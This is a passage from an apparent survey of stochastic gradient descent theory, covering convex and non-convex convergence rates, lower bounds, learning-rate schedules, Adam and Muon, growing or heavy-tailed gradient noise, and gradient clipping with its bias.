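The bound still concerns the mean over many runs. Using Markov's inequality to guarantee a single run with failure probability p requires reducing the mean to p times its value, which takes 1/p² times as many steps, or 10,000 times as many for p = 0.01. Ghadimi and Lan instead make about log₂(2/p) independent runs and keep the output whose gradient is estimated to be smallest on fresh samples. For p = 0.01, they need eight runs. Each has at least an even chance of ending with a squared gradient norm no more than twice the bound, so all eight miss with probability at most 1/256. The total number of steps in the runs grows only with log(1/p), and choosing among the outputs takes additional samples of order σ²/(pε²), up to logarithmic factors.

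### Faster rates for convex losses

For a convex loss the proof can follow the squared distance to a minimizer x* instead of the loss, as Robbins and Monro's did:

E‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² = E‖x_t − x*‖² − 2γE⟨∇f(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ + γ²E‖g_t‖².

Unbiasedness has removed the noise from the inner product, and convexity makes the inner product at least f(x_t) − f*. Suppose E‖g_t‖² is at most G², and let D be the initial distance to x*. Summing as before gives

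(1/T) Σ E[f(x_t) − f*] ≤ D²/(2γT) + γG²/2,

and the step γ = D/(G√T) turns the right-hand side into DG/√T. A convex loss is never higher at the average of several points than its average over those points, so the same bound holds at the mean of the iterates, and no random draw is necessary. The argument does not use smoothness. It also works for losses with kinks, where a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the graph from below, takes the place of the gradient.

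Strong convexity allows the rate 1/T. For γ_t ≤ 1/L, Weissmann shows that the mean squared distance e_t to the minimizer satisfies

e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − μγ_t)e_t + γ_t²σ².

Step sizes proportional to 1/t balance the contraction against the noise, and e_t falls in proportion to 1/t. Because the loss is smooth, the excess loss does too. Under the PL condition, the descent inequality gives a similar recursion directly for the excess loss, with the same rate.

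| Loss | Step size | Guarantee after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, non-convex | √(2Δ/(LTσ²)) | Average squared gradient norm at most √(8ΔLσ²/T) |
| Convex, E‖g_t‖² ≤ G² | D/(G√T) | Excess loss at the average iterate at most DG/√T |
| Smooth, strongly convex | 2/(μt + 2L) | Excess loss at the last iterate of order 1/T |

No method can improve the two convex rates in general, because T noisy readings give limited information about the loss. Suppose the loss on the interval from −1 to 1 is either δx or −δx, and each reading of the slope is +1 or −1 with mean δ or −δ. Telling these two cases apart is like telling which way a slightly unfair coin is biased, which takes about 1/δ² flips. If δ = 1/√T, any method will often choose the wrong case, and its excess loss is then of order 1/√T. In the strongly convex case, minimizing (x − a)²/2 for an unknown a amounts to estimating a mean. With normally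 distributed noise of variance σ², no estimator based on T samples has a worst-case mean squared error below σ²/T.

### A wrong guess about the curvature

The 1/T rate depends on knowing μ, at least roughly. With step size θ/t, each update multiplies the squared distance to the optimum by about 1 − 2μθ/t, ignoring noise, so the influence of the starting point shrinks like t^(−2μθ). This is slower than 1/t if θ is below 1/(2μ).

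*Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues, 2009) shows how much overestimating the curvature can slow convergence, even without noise. Its example is f(x) = x²/10, which has curvature 0.2. Someone who believes the curvature is 1 will use steps of 1/t. The update is then x_{t+1} = (1 − 1/(5t))x_t, so x_t shrinks only like t^(−1/5). Starting from 1, it is still about 0.0136 after a billion steps (the paper gives a slightly higher figure, above 0.015). Steps of 5/t would have reached the minimum in one step. For f(x) = x⁴, which is not strongly convex, 1/t steps reduce the distance to the minimum no faster than 1/√(ln t).

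The longer steps of the general convex case are much safer, because multiplying the step size D/(G√T) by a factor θ multiplies the bound by at most the larger of θ and 1/θ.

### Averaging the iterates

Averaging makes it possible to combine long steps with the 1/T rate. For f(x) = μx²/2 and a constant step size, the update can be written as μx_t = (x_t − x_{t+1})/γ − n_t. Averaging both sides over the run gives

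x̄ = (x_0 − x_T)/(μγT) − (n_0 + … + n_{T−1})/(μT).

If the noise has variance σ² at every step, the last term has variance σ²/(μ²T), whatever the step size. With μ = σ = 1, γ = 0.1 and x_0 = 1, the last iterate after 10,000 steps is typically about 0.23 from the minimum, while the average of the iterates is about 0.01 away.

When the curvature varies, iterates with a constant step fluctuate unevenly around the minimum, so their average is slightly off the minimum. Polyak-Ruppert averaging, which Boris Polyak and David Ruppert proposed independently, therefore uses steps that shrink in proportion to t^(−a), with a between 1/2 and 1. *Multi-level stochastic approximation algorithms* (2013) includes a version of the main result, that the average achieves the optimal rate and the optimal asymptotic covariance whatever the constant in front of the steps.

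Averaging can also slow convergence. Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011), in *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that for strongly convex losses with kinks, the average over a whole run with 1/t steps can have an error of order log(T)/T. The extra log(T) factor comes from the early iterates. If the iterate at step t is off by 1/t and all the errors point the same way, their average is about log(T)/T. Averaging only a fixed final fraction of the run, such as the second half, restores the 1/T rate.

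### Guarantees for the last iterate

For a convex loss with kinks and steps proportional to 1/√t, the best guarantee for the last iterate is log(T)/√T, and Harvey and colleagues showed in 2019 that the logarithm cannot be removed. The slope does not shrink near a kink, so the iterates keep jumping across the minimum. The size of the extra factor depends on the number of parameters d, and *The Convergence Rate of SGD's Final Iterate* (2021) gives a lower bound of order log(d)/√T. For smooth convex losses, *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* (Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues, 2025) proves a rate of 1/√T up to logarithmic factors without assuming that the variance is bounded everywhere.

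A better step-size schedule removes the logarithm. In *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal*, Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli (2019) keep the step at D/(G√T), where D is the diameter of the region, for the first half of the run. They halve it for the next quarter, halve it again for the next eighth, and so on. The last iterate's expected excess loss is then at most 15DG/√T. The first half brings the iterates close to the minimum, and the shrinking steps then reduce the jumps. A similar modification of 1/t steps gives a rate of 1/T in the strongly convex case.

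This schedule requires knowing T, and Jain and colleagues conjectured that every optimal schedule does. Kornowski and Shamir (2026) proved this in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*. No fixed sequence of step sizes guarantees an error below order √(log(T)/T) at every stopping time T, even with exact gradients. If a run stops right after a large step, that step may have moved x away from a minimum at a kink, so every step must be small. But the steps must also add up to roughly √T or more, or SGD would not reach the minimum of a shallow function. Together these requirements keep the steps near 1/√t most of the time, and a refined version of Harvey and colleagues' example then applies. Steps proportional to 1/√(t log t) achieve the bound. Not knowing T therefore increases the error bound by a modest factor of order √(ln T), which is about 3.7 at a million steps.

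### Why ε^−4 is the best possible order

Arjevani and colleagues proved that no method, including those with momentum or adaptive step sizes, can improve on the ε^−4 rate of the non-convex bound under the same assumptions. Their result covers any algorithm that chooses each query based on the earlier answers, whether deterministically or at random. The oracle answers each query with the exact loss and an unbiased gradient estimate with variance at most σ². In the worst case, every such algorithm needs at least cΔLσ²/ε⁴ queries to find an ε-stationary point, where c is a universal constant.

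The proof uses a function that Carmon and colleagues built for exact gradients. At the origin, the function slopes only along the first coordinate. The slope along the second coordinate appears once the first exceeds 1/2 in absolute value, the slope along the third once the second does, and so on. The gradient stays large until the last coordinate has moved far from zero, so an algorithm that follows the gradients must move the coordinates away from zero in order.

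The chain's length is limited because the loss can fall by at most Δ in total. On an L-smooth function, a slope of ε can fall to zero over a distance of ε/L, which lowers the loss by about ε²/L. Each link lowers the loss by about that much, so the chain can have on the order of ΔL/ε² links. With exact gradients, each link takes at least one query.

Arjevani and colleagues then add noise exactly where it does most harm. Their oracle reports every derivative correctly except the one that would reveal the next link. With probability p it returns this derivative divided by p, and otherwise it returns zero. The estimate is right on average. Since the derivative is of order ε, the variance is of order ε²/p, so p can be as small as order ε²/σ² without exceeding σ². An algorithm thus waits for about σ²/ε² queries at every link, and

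(ΔL/ε²) · (σ²/ε²) = ΔLσ²/ε⁴.

Zeroing the whole gradient at random would be simpler, but the variance would grow with the length of the chain. Querying many points at once does not help the algorithm, because a single random draw determines whether any of them reveals the next link.

For convex functions, the number of queries needed without noise and the number needed to average out the noise add instead of multiplying. When the noise term dominates, the best methods find a point with a small gradient in about σ²/ε² queries. Drori and Shamir showed that SGD can need on the order of ε^−4 queries even for convex functions, so it is optimal for finding small gradients only when the loss may be non-convex.

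The upper and lower bounds depend on Δ, L, σ and ε in the same way, but their constants differ greatly. With Δ = L = σ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the constants in the basic version of the proof give a lower bound of about 16,000 queries, while the guarantee for SGD requires 8 trillion. At ε = 0.1, the construction cannot include even one link. The 80,000 steps calculated above are enough, but no theorem shows that they are necessary.

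The basic version covers only algorithms, such as SGD started at the origin, that never move along a coordinate before a gradient estimate has shown a nonzero derivative there. For these algorithms, the space needs only one dimension per link in the chain. Other algorithms could guess the next link, so Arjevani and colleagues rotate the chain randomly inside a much larger space, where almost any guess is nearly perpendicular to the links not yet found. The dimension then has to be about (ΔL/ε²)²σ²/ε², up to logarithms. Ignoring constants, that is a trillion for ε = 0.01. The theorem therefore does not exclude faster methods in low dimensions. Large neural networks have many parameters, but their losses need not resemble the chain.

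### How smoother estimates give ε^−3

The hard oracle has an unnatural feature. As soon as a coordinate crosses its threshold, the noise jumps to the next one, so the same random draw can give very different estimates at two neighboring points. Mean-squared smoothness excludes this. If z is the random draw, for instance the choice of training example, the condition is

E‖g(x, z) − g(y, z)‖² ≤ L̄²‖x − y‖².

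An algorithm can exploit the condition by evaluating the same example at the old and the new parameters. SPIDER, a method by Fang and colleagues, maintains a gradient estimate v_t by adding only the change:

v_t = v_{t−1} + g(x_t, z) − g(x_{t−1}, z).

If each step has length ε/L̄, the estimated change in the gradient has variance at most ε², or ε²/B when averaged over B examples. After q steps the accumulated variance is at most qε²/B, so setting B = q keeps it within ε². Computing a fresh, accurate gradient estimate every q steps takes about σ²/ε² examples, which brings the average per step to about q + σ²/(ε²q). This is smallest at q = σ/ε, where it is of order σ/ε. The method needs about ΔL̄/ε² steps, and therefore about ΔL̄σ/ε³ queries in total. For ε = 0.01 and all other constants equal to 1, that is a million queries, compared with 100 million for SGD.

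Arjevani and colleagues proved that this order is also the best possible. Their proof replaces the abrupt switch in the noise with a gradual one. To satisfy the condition despite the rare, large readings, the underlying function must be smoother, with L of order L̄ε/σ. Substituting this into ΔLσ²/ε⁴ gives ΔL̄σ/ε³. They left open whether ε^−3 is achievable with only one query per random draw. Ordinary training code makes one query per draw, since it computes the gradient of a batch only at the current parameters.

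### Learning-rate schedules in language-model training

For a given T, the non-convex bound is smallest when all the steps are equal, so it doesn't explain why lowering the learning rate towards the end would help. Yet people who train language models nearly always lower it, and the loss drops sharply when they start lowering it. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that a last-iterate bound for convex losses with kinks reproduces this drop. The bound is essentially due to Defazio and colleagues and holds for any learning-rate schedule.

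For 50,000 steps and the best constant in front of each schedule, the last-iterate bound is about 3.5DG/√T for a constant step size, about 2.2DG/√T if the step size falls linearly to zero over the last fifth of the run, and 2DG/√T if it falls linearly from the beginning. The bound for the constant schedule is larger because it contains a logarithm, which the cooldown removes.

The bound's curve over time has the same shape as the validation loss of a 210-million-parameter Llama-type model. A standard bound on the best iterate so far does not have this shape. In the theory, the best learning rate is also about twice as large for the common cosine schedule as for a constant schedule with cooldown, which agrees with earlier experiments.

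The bound's predictions about new runs are stronger evidence than agreement in shape, which could be a coincidence. Schaipp and colleagues took a schedule tuned for 50,000 steps and extended it to 100,000 and 200,000. The bound implied that the learning rate in the added part should be 0.525 and 0.375 times the original, respectively. Using these values lowered the loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the learning rate unchanged, which would have needed 6 to 7 percent more training to reach the same loss. In another test, on a 124-million-parameter model, the bound implied that decay over the whole run needs about twice the learning rate of a 20 percent cooldown. A sweep over learning rates found almost exactly this ratio, and decay over the whole run reached a final loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with the short cooldown.

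The theorem covers SGD on convex losses, but these networks have non-convex losses and were trained with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step separately. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the convex theory fits. One clue is that the sharp drop appears in the bound only if the gradient norms do not go to zero, which may be due to kinks in the loss or persistent noise. The constants D and G are unknown in practice, so the bound can be used to compare schedules but not to predict how low the loss will go. The models are also small by current standards.

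### Adam, Muon and the same worst case

Adam, the basis of AdamW, divides a running average of the gradient estimates by the square root of a running average of their squares, separately for each parameter. It uses only gradient estimates, so the ε^−4 lower bound applies to it too. Any advantage Adam has over SGD must come from features of real losses that worst-case losses lack.

The same is true of Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices. It takes a running average of the gradient matrix and pushes all its singular values towards 1 while keeping the singular vectors, so the update has a similar size in every singular direction. *HTMuon* (2026) gives an ε^−4 bound for a variant of Muon, the same order as for Muon itself and for SGD with momentum. The bound uses the nuclear norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its singular values and is never smaller than the usual norm. *Free Heavy-Tailed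 Lunch for Muon* (2026) proves that, under this norm, no method based on gradient estimates can have a better dependence on the dimension than Muon.

Muon's update is generally biased even when the gradient estimate is not. For a 1×1 matrix, setting the singular value to 1 keeps only the sign. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 and the estimate is 1 with probability 0.2 and −0.125 with probability 0.8. The estimate is unbiased, but its sign is wrong four times out of five, so without the running average Muon would move uphill in expectation. The noise therefore has to be averaged out before the singular values are set to 1. In the bound of *Improved Convergence Rates of Muon Optimizer for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), a fixed batch size b and a fixed momentum leave a noise term that approaches 2σ√(n/b) however small the steps become, where n is a dimension of the matrix. The ε^−4 result in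 *HTMuon* deals with this by making the batch size equal to the number of steps.

Practical implementations of Muon also replace the exact singular value decomposition with a few rounds of a polynomial approximation, the Newton-Schulz iteration. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) analyzes this version for smooth losses with unbiased gradient estimates of bounded variance. The approximation error is hard to control because the tuned polynomials do not preserve the order of the singular values or map 1 to itself. Most existing bounds cover the average or best iterate rather than the last. Muon's steps need not shrink as the gradient does, so the iterates may keep oscillating around a stationary point. *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2026) cites examples in which a generalized form of the practical method fails to converge when the gradients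 are noisy.

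## Growing variance, heavy tails and gradient clipping

The ε^−4 rate and most of the other guarantees so far assume that a single number σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates everywhere. Fitting a straight line by least squares is enough to break this assumption. Let each example have a feature z, which is 0 or √2 with equal probability, and a target y = zx* + r, where r is an independent measurement error with mean zero and variance 1. The expected loss is (x − x*)²/2 plus a constant, so the true gradient is x − x*. A single example gives the estimate z²(x − x*) − zr, whose variance is

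(x − x*)² + 1.

The gradients of individual examples differ more the further x is from the solution, and at a distance of 10 their variance is 101. Patel, Zhang and Tian (2021), in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a regression problem with these moments as their simplest counterexample to bounded variance.

SGD copes well with this problem. The mean squared error e_t obeys

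e_{t+1} = (1 − 2γ + 2γ²)e_t + γ².

For γ = 0.1, the mean squared error of SGD settles at about 0.056, slightly above the 0.053 for noise of constant variance. The pull towards the solution grows as fast as the noise, so the growing noise only lowers the largest usable step size. At γ = 1.2, exact gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the solution by −0.2 at each step and converges quickly, while the mean squared error of SGD grows by at least 48 percent per step.

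Many older proofs assume that E‖g_t‖² ≤ G² at every point, which is stronger than bounded variance. On an unbounded domain, this assumption contradicts strong convexity. The norm of the mean of g_t is at most its root-mean-square norm, so ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ G everywhere. But strong convexity implies that ‖∇f(x)‖ is at least μ‖x − x*‖, which exceeds G when x is more than G/μ from the minimizer x*. Theorems that need both conditions therefore have to confine x to a bounded region.

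### Variance that grows with the gradient or the loss

The mildest relaxation lets the noise grow with the true gradient:

E_t‖g_t‖² ≤ B‖∇f(x_t)‖² + C.

Bounded variance is the case B = 1 and C = σ². Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis needed only this condition for their convergence theorem. If C = 0, SGD needs only about ε^−2 steps, like exact gradient descent, but then every example's gradient must be zero wherever the average gradient is zero.

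Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, proved that a sum of just two functions can violate the condition even with C > 0. The following pair does so. For x ≥ 1, let

f_1(x) = x(1 + sin √x) and f_2(x) = x(1 − sin √x),

continued smoothly to the left. Both are non-negative with bounded curvature. Their average is x, whose slope is always 1. Yet wherever √x is a multiple of π, the two slopes differ from 1 by √x/2 in opposite directions, so the variance is x/4. At x ≈ 987 it is about 247, and it keeps growing while the true gradient stays the same.

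The loss grows too, however, and Khaled and Richtárik's remedy is to add it to the bound:

E_t‖g_t‖² ≤ 2A(f(x_t) − f*) + B‖∇f(x_t)‖² + C.

They call this expected smoothness, and it is also known as the ABC condition. Its great advantage is that one need not assume it when SGD draws training examples at random. Suppose the loss f_i on each example is L_i-smooth and bounded below. A gradient step of size 1/L_i lowers f_i by at least ‖∇f_i(x)‖²/(2L_i), and it cannot take f_i below its infimum, so

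‖∇f_i(x)‖² ≤ 2L_i(f_i(x) − inf f_i).

Averaging over the examples gives the ABC condition with A equal to the largest L_i and B = 0. The constant C is 2A times the gap between f* and the average of the infima of the individual losses. This gap measures how much the examples conflict, and it is zero if some x minimizes the loss on every example.

The extra term means that noise can feed on itself, because a high loss permits more noise, which can raise the loss further. In the descent inequality, the excess loss can grow by a factor of up to 1 + LAγ² per step. If γ is at most 1/√(LAT), these factors multiply to less than e over T steps, and the growth does no lasting harm. Khaled and Richtárik's guarantee is that

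T = (12ΔL/ε²) · max{B, 12ΔA/ε², 2C/ε²}

steps are enough for a gradient norm of ε. The order is still ε^−4, though the constants are worse. With all of them equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.44 million steps, compared with 80,000 under bounded variance.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent for Nonconvex Learning without Bounded Gradient Assumptions* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2019) had already obtained the usual rate, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth, non-negative losses. It also showed that if f satisfies the PL condition and every example has a zero gradient at the minimizer, SGD with a constant step size shrinks the excess loss by a constant factor per step.

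Khaled and Richtárik tested how well the ABC condition describes the gradients in a regularized logistic regression with 32,561 examples. They ran SGD for 500 steps and measured the mean squared gradient of the individual examples every five steps. The best fit of the ABC form had B = 0 and a mean squared residual of 0.413, compared with 0.57 for a fit based only on the squared gradient. The fitted coefficient of the excess loss was 10.09, close to the value of 9 that their theory predicts. The experiment covers only one small problem, but it supports the idea that the loss predicts the noise better than the gradient does.

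Changing how examples are sampled can reduce A. Under uniform sampling, A is determined by the largest L_i. Drawing each example with probability proportional to L_i, and reweighting its gradient to keep the estimate unbiased, replaces the largest L_i with the average.

### Variance that grows with distance

Some natural estimators violate even the ABC condition. *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (Alacaoglu, Malitsky and Wright, 2025) considers quadratic losses whose matrix is so large that each gradient estimate uses only one random column. A two-dimensional example is f(x) = (x_1 − x_2)²/4, with an unbiased estimate that equals x_1·(1, −1) or x_2·(−1, 1), each with probability one half. On the line x_1 = x_2 = s, the loss and the gradient are both zero, but the variance is 2s², which grows without bound as |s| increases.

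The Blum-Gladyshev condition covers this case:

E_t‖n_t‖² ≤ κ²‖x_t − x_0‖² + σ².

Julius Blum used a condition of this kind in his 1954 paper on convergence with probability one, as did E. G. Gladyshev in 1965. Alacaoglu and colleagues note that the ABC condition implies this condition for smooth losses, because the excess loss and the squared gradient grow at most as fast as the squared distance from a minimizer.

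For convex losses, this much weaker condition need not cost anything in the order of the rate. Alacaoglu and colleagues build on a method by Neu and Okolo, which pulls every iterate slightly back towards the starting point:

x_{t+1} = βx_0 + (1 − β)x_t − γg_t, with β = 1/T and γ = 1/(κ√T).

The growing part of the noise adds at most γ²κ²‖x_t − x_0‖², which equals ‖x_t − x_0‖²/T, to the expected squared distance from the minimizer. The pull offsets this with a term of about the same size, and the excess loss falls at the optimal rate of 1/√T. Alacaoglu and colleagues extended the method to step sizes that do not require knowing T. Without such a pull, convergence can be slower. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) notes that the usual steps proportional to 1/√t give a rate of suboptimal order under this condition.

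If the loss on every example is convex and L-smooth, it is enough to assume that the noise has finite variance at one solution. A gradient step of size at most 2/L on such a loss never moves two points further apart. In *Stochastic Krasnoselskii-Mann Iterations*, Cortild, Cartis and Peypouquet (2026) study general random maps with this property. They show that if the variance is finite at a solution p, then at any x it is at most twice that value plus 2‖x − p‖². The expected squared distance to p can then grow by only a small factor at each step, and the product of these factors is finite if the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Cortild and colleagues recover the complexity of order ε^−4 that earlier work had proved under uniformly bounded variance.

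### Why non-convex losses need ε^−6 queries

Without convexity, nothing prevents the minimizers from lying far away in a very noisy region. Fazla, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance*, proved that under the Blum-Gladyshev condition every algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

κ²LΔ³/ε⁶ + σ²LΔ/ε⁴

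queries to find an ε-stationary point of a smooth loss. The second term is the familiar one for bounded variance.

Their hard function makes the algorithm move away from its starting point before it reaches the difficult part. Along one coordinate, the function descends with a slope of 2ε over a distance of Δ/(4ε), which accounts for half of the total descent Δ. The other coordinates contain the chain that Arjevani and colleagues used for the ε^−4 bound, but it is flat for the first half of that distance and reaches its full height only at the end. By then the squared distance from the start is Δ²/(16ε²), and the condition allows a variance of κ² times that. Replacing σ² in ΔLσ²/ε⁴ with this variance gives the new term. With Δ = κ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the algorithm has to move 250 units and then follow the chain with a noise variance of about 62,500. The theorem applies only to small ε, below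 about 0.002 if Δ = L = 1.

No loss of this kind can force an algorithm much further from its starting point. Over a run of SGD that reaches a gradient norm of ε, the step sizes add up to about 4Δ/ε² and the average gradient norm is at most about ε, so the gradient steps cover a distance of at most about 4Δ/ε. Fazla and colleagues use this to show that ordinary SGD matches the lower bound. At every step they average a number of gradient estimates proportional to κ²‖x_t − x_0‖² + σ², which keeps the variance of the average constant. The expected total number of estimates is of order ε^−6.

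They also match it with an anchored method called PASTA, which works in epochs. Within an epoch, each step pulls x_t towards the point a where the epoch began:

x_{t+1} = λγa + (1 − λγ)x_t − γg_t.

This is an SGD step on f(x) + (λ/2)‖x − a‖². With λ = 2L, the quadratic term outweighs any negative curvature of f, so the sum is strongly convex, and this can offset the growing noise. The minimizer of the sum is generally not a stationary point of f, so the method moves the anchor a to the last iterate and starts again. It runs for about ε^−2 epochs of about ε^−2 steps each and averages about ε^−2 estimates at a typical step, so it again uses about ε^−6 estimates in total. The proof for the anchored version also assumes that the true gradients are bounded, an assumption the version with growing batches does not need for smooth losses.

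Mean-squared smoothness lowers the rate from ε^−6 to ε^−4 when the variance can grow with distance, compared with ε^−4 to ε^−3 when it is bounded. The PL condition removes almost all of the slowdown from growing variance, because it implies that the squared distance to the nearest minimizer is at most 2/μ times the excess loss. Noise that grows with distance therefore shrinks as the loss falls, and SGD with one estimate per step needs about 1/ε steps to reach an excess loss of ε, up to a logarithmic factor. The table gives the orders for smooth losses without such extra structure.

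| Condition | Bound | Queries for a gradient norm of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Strong growth | E‖g‖² ≤ B‖∇f‖² | ε^−2 |
| Bounded variance | E‖g‖² ≤ ‖∇f‖² + σ² | ε^−4 |
| Relaxed growth | E‖g‖² ≤ B‖∇f‖² + C | ε^−4 |
| ABC | E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(f − f*) + B‖∇f‖² + C | ε^−4 |
| Blum-Gladyshev | E‖n‖² ≤ κ²‖x − x_0‖² + σ² | ε^−6 |

Growing batches require an estimate of κ. Upadhyay, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Variance*, avoid this by normalizing the steps. Their method keeps a running average v_t of the gradient estimates and moves a fixed distance in its direction:

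x_{t+1} = x_t − γv_t/‖v_t‖, v_{t+1} = (1 − η)v_t + ηg_{t+1}.

Every step has length γ, however large the gradient estimate, so after T steps x is at most γT from the start. The paper sets γ proportional to T^(−5/6) and η to T^(−2/3), and a rough calculation shows why. The total distance is then at most about T^(1/6), and the largest standard deviation of the noise is of the same order. The running average covers about T^(2/3) recent estimates, which divides the standard deviation by T^(1/3) and leaves T^(−1/6). Over those T^(2/3) steps x moves by up to about T^(−1/6), so the averaged gradients are out of date by up to L times that distance. The T steps can lower the objective by at most Δ in total, so the typical gradient norm cannot stay above Δ/(γT), which is also of order T^(−1/6). Reaching a gradient norm of ε therefore takes about ε^−6 steps, with one estimate each.

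The constants are so large that, if Δ = L = κ = 1, the leading term of the bound guarantees a gradient norm of 0.1 only after about 4 trillion steps, even with the best constant in front of γ. This is a worst-case guarantee, and growing variance may matter little in an easier problem, as the least-squares example shows.

### Losses without a global smoothness constant

All these rates assume that a single constant L bounds the curvature everywhere. Patel and colleagues give a small neural network whose loss has unbounded curvature. The network multiplies its input by four weights in a row and applies a sigmoid, and the loss includes a penalty on large weights. The data consist of two equally likely examples. At the weights (1, −1, w, w), the variance of the gradient estimate is at least w⁴/16, which grows faster than even the Blum-Gladyshev condition allows.

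Patel and colleagues assume only that the loss is bounded below and that, on every bounded region, its smoothness constant and the size of the gradient estimates are bounded. These bounds can grow at any rate from one region to the next. They conclude that, if the step sizes satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, SGD with probability one either converges to a stationary point or diverges to infinity. Their proof follows each run only while it stays within a ball of radius R, where all the constants are finite and the Robbins-Siegmund theorem applies. Since R is arbitrary, the loss converges and the gradient goes to zero in almost every run that stays bounded.

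Such a run may not settle at a single point. On some smooth losses with a spiral valley, even gradient descent with infinitely small steps circles forever, approaching a whole ring of stationary points. This cannot happen if the stationary points are isolated, as they are in Louzi's theorem.

The theorem gives no rate, and none is possible under assumptions this general, because for any proposed rate one can construct a loss and noise that violate it. SGD can also diverge under these assumptions. Patel and colleagues rule out a diverging loss by adding a condition that links the noise to the local curvature, though they write that they have no simple interpretation of it. Linear regression satisfies this condition. Its loss goes to infinity with the distance from the solution, so x_t cannot diverge either, and SGD converges to the solution.

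### Infinite variance

The same theorem also allows noise with infinite variance. Patel and colleagues illustrate this with the loss E[x^X], where X is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and x lies between 1 and some number below e ≈ 2.72. The expected loss is 1/(1 − ln x), which is smooth on that interval. But the gradient for a single draw of X, X·x^(X−1), has finite variance only for x below √e ≈ 1.65, because very large gradients are too frequent beyond that point.

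With such noise, the usual analysis fails at the first step. For f(x) = x²/2,

E_t[x_{t+1}²] = (1 − γ)²x_t² + γ²E_t[n_t²],

and if the last term is infinite, so is the expected loss after a single step, however small γ is. Later steps cannot repair this, because they only multiply the infinite value by a positive number and add to it.

A typical run may still do well. Suppose E‖n_t‖^p ≤ σ^p for some p between 1 and 2. With steps 1/t on the quadratic, x_{T+1} is minus the average of T noise values, and its size is typically at most about σT^(−(p−1)/p). For p = 1.5 this is σT^(−1/3), or 0.01σ after a million steps, compared with 0.001σ if the variance is finite. The risk of a bad run remains substantial, since the probability of an error ten times the typical one can be of order 10^(−1.5), or about 3 percent.

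If SGD samples from a finite training set, the gradient noise has finite variance at any given point. Infinite variance is then an idealization of noise whose measured variance keeps rising with more samples, because a few extreme values dominate it. Over T steps, the largest noise value can reach about σT^(1/p).

### What clipping and normalization recover

Gradient clipping limits the damage from extreme values. It shortens every estimate longer than a threshold c to length c and leaves the others alone:

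clip(g) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖).

The clipped estimate always has finite variance, but it is biased. A rough calculation shows how to balance the two effects. If the true gradient is no longer than c/2, the bias is at most of order σ^p/c^(p−1), because only noise longer than c/2 contributes. The second moment is at most of order σ^p c^(2−p), as long as the gradient is not much larger than σ. Take σ = 1. To make the bias as small as ε, the threshold must be about ε^(−1/(p−1)), and the second moment is then about ε^(−(2−p)/(p−1)). Using this in place of σ² in the ε^−4 bound gives

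ε^(−(3p−2)/(p−1)) steps.

Reaching a gradient norm of ε takes on the order of ε^−4 steps when p = 2 and ε^−5 when p = 1.5. For ε = 0.01, lowering p from 2 to 1.5 raises the number of steps from about 100 million to about 10 billion, with a clipping threshold of about 10,000 at p = 1.5.

The chain used to prove the ε^−4 lower bound also indicates that no method can improve on clipping's order. Each query reveals the next link with probability q, and a bound on the variance keeps q at or above about ε². If only the p-th moment is bounded, q can be as small as about ε^(p/(p−1)), which is ε³ for p = 1.5. Each link then takes about ε^−3 queries, so a chain of about ε^−2 links takes about ε^−5 queries, the same order as clipping.

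Clipping also makes individual runs more reliable. Without it, when p = 1.5, reducing the failure probability by a factor of 100 can make the error bound about 22 times larger. With clipping, no single term can exceed c, so sums have much lighter tails and the error bound grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability.

Normalized steps with a running average achieve the same order without a clipping threshold. The calculation is the same as for the method of Upadhyay and colleagues, except that averaging over 1/η estimates now leaves noise of about η^((p−1)/p). Balancing this noise against the error from outdated gradients and the remaining descent again gives the exponent (3p−2)/(p−1). As with Muon, the averaging has to come before the normalization.

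Both techniques also help when there is no noise. Suppose gradient descent minimizes f(x) = x⁴/4 from x = 10 with step size γ = 0.1. The gradient at that point is 1,000, so the first step lands at −90 and later steps go much further out. With the gradient clipped at 1, x moves towards the minimum by 0.1 per step. The curvature of this loss grows with its gradient. For such losses, clipped SGD needs on the order of ε^−4 queries under suitable noise assumptions, a result that Upadhyay and colleagues credit to Zhang and colleagues.

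### The bias of clipping and its error floor

A threshold that grows as ε shrinks keeps the bias under control. A fixed threshold does not, and the bias can even reverse the direction of the update. Suppose a gradient estimate is +10 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is

0.1 · 10 − 0.9 · 1 = +0.1.

Clipped at 1, the estimates are +1 and −1, with mean

0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 1 = −0.8.

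SGD should decrease x slightly, but with clipping it increases x on average, and eight times as fast.

If f(x) = x²/2 and the gradient noise is +9.9 with probability 0.1 and −1.1 with probability 0.9, the gradient estimate at x = 0.1 is either 10 or −1. The noise has mean zero and σ ≈ 3.3. With a clipping threshold of c = 1, the average clipped estimate is zero at x ≈ 0.99, so clipped SGD settles around that point instead of the minimum at 0. Smaller steps keep it closer to 0.99. As c approaches zero, only the sign of each estimate matters, and the resting point moves to 1.1. Up to a constant, f is the average of (x − a)²/2 over data points a, with 10% at −9.9 and 90% at 1.1. SGD finds their mean, while clipping pulls the result towards their median.

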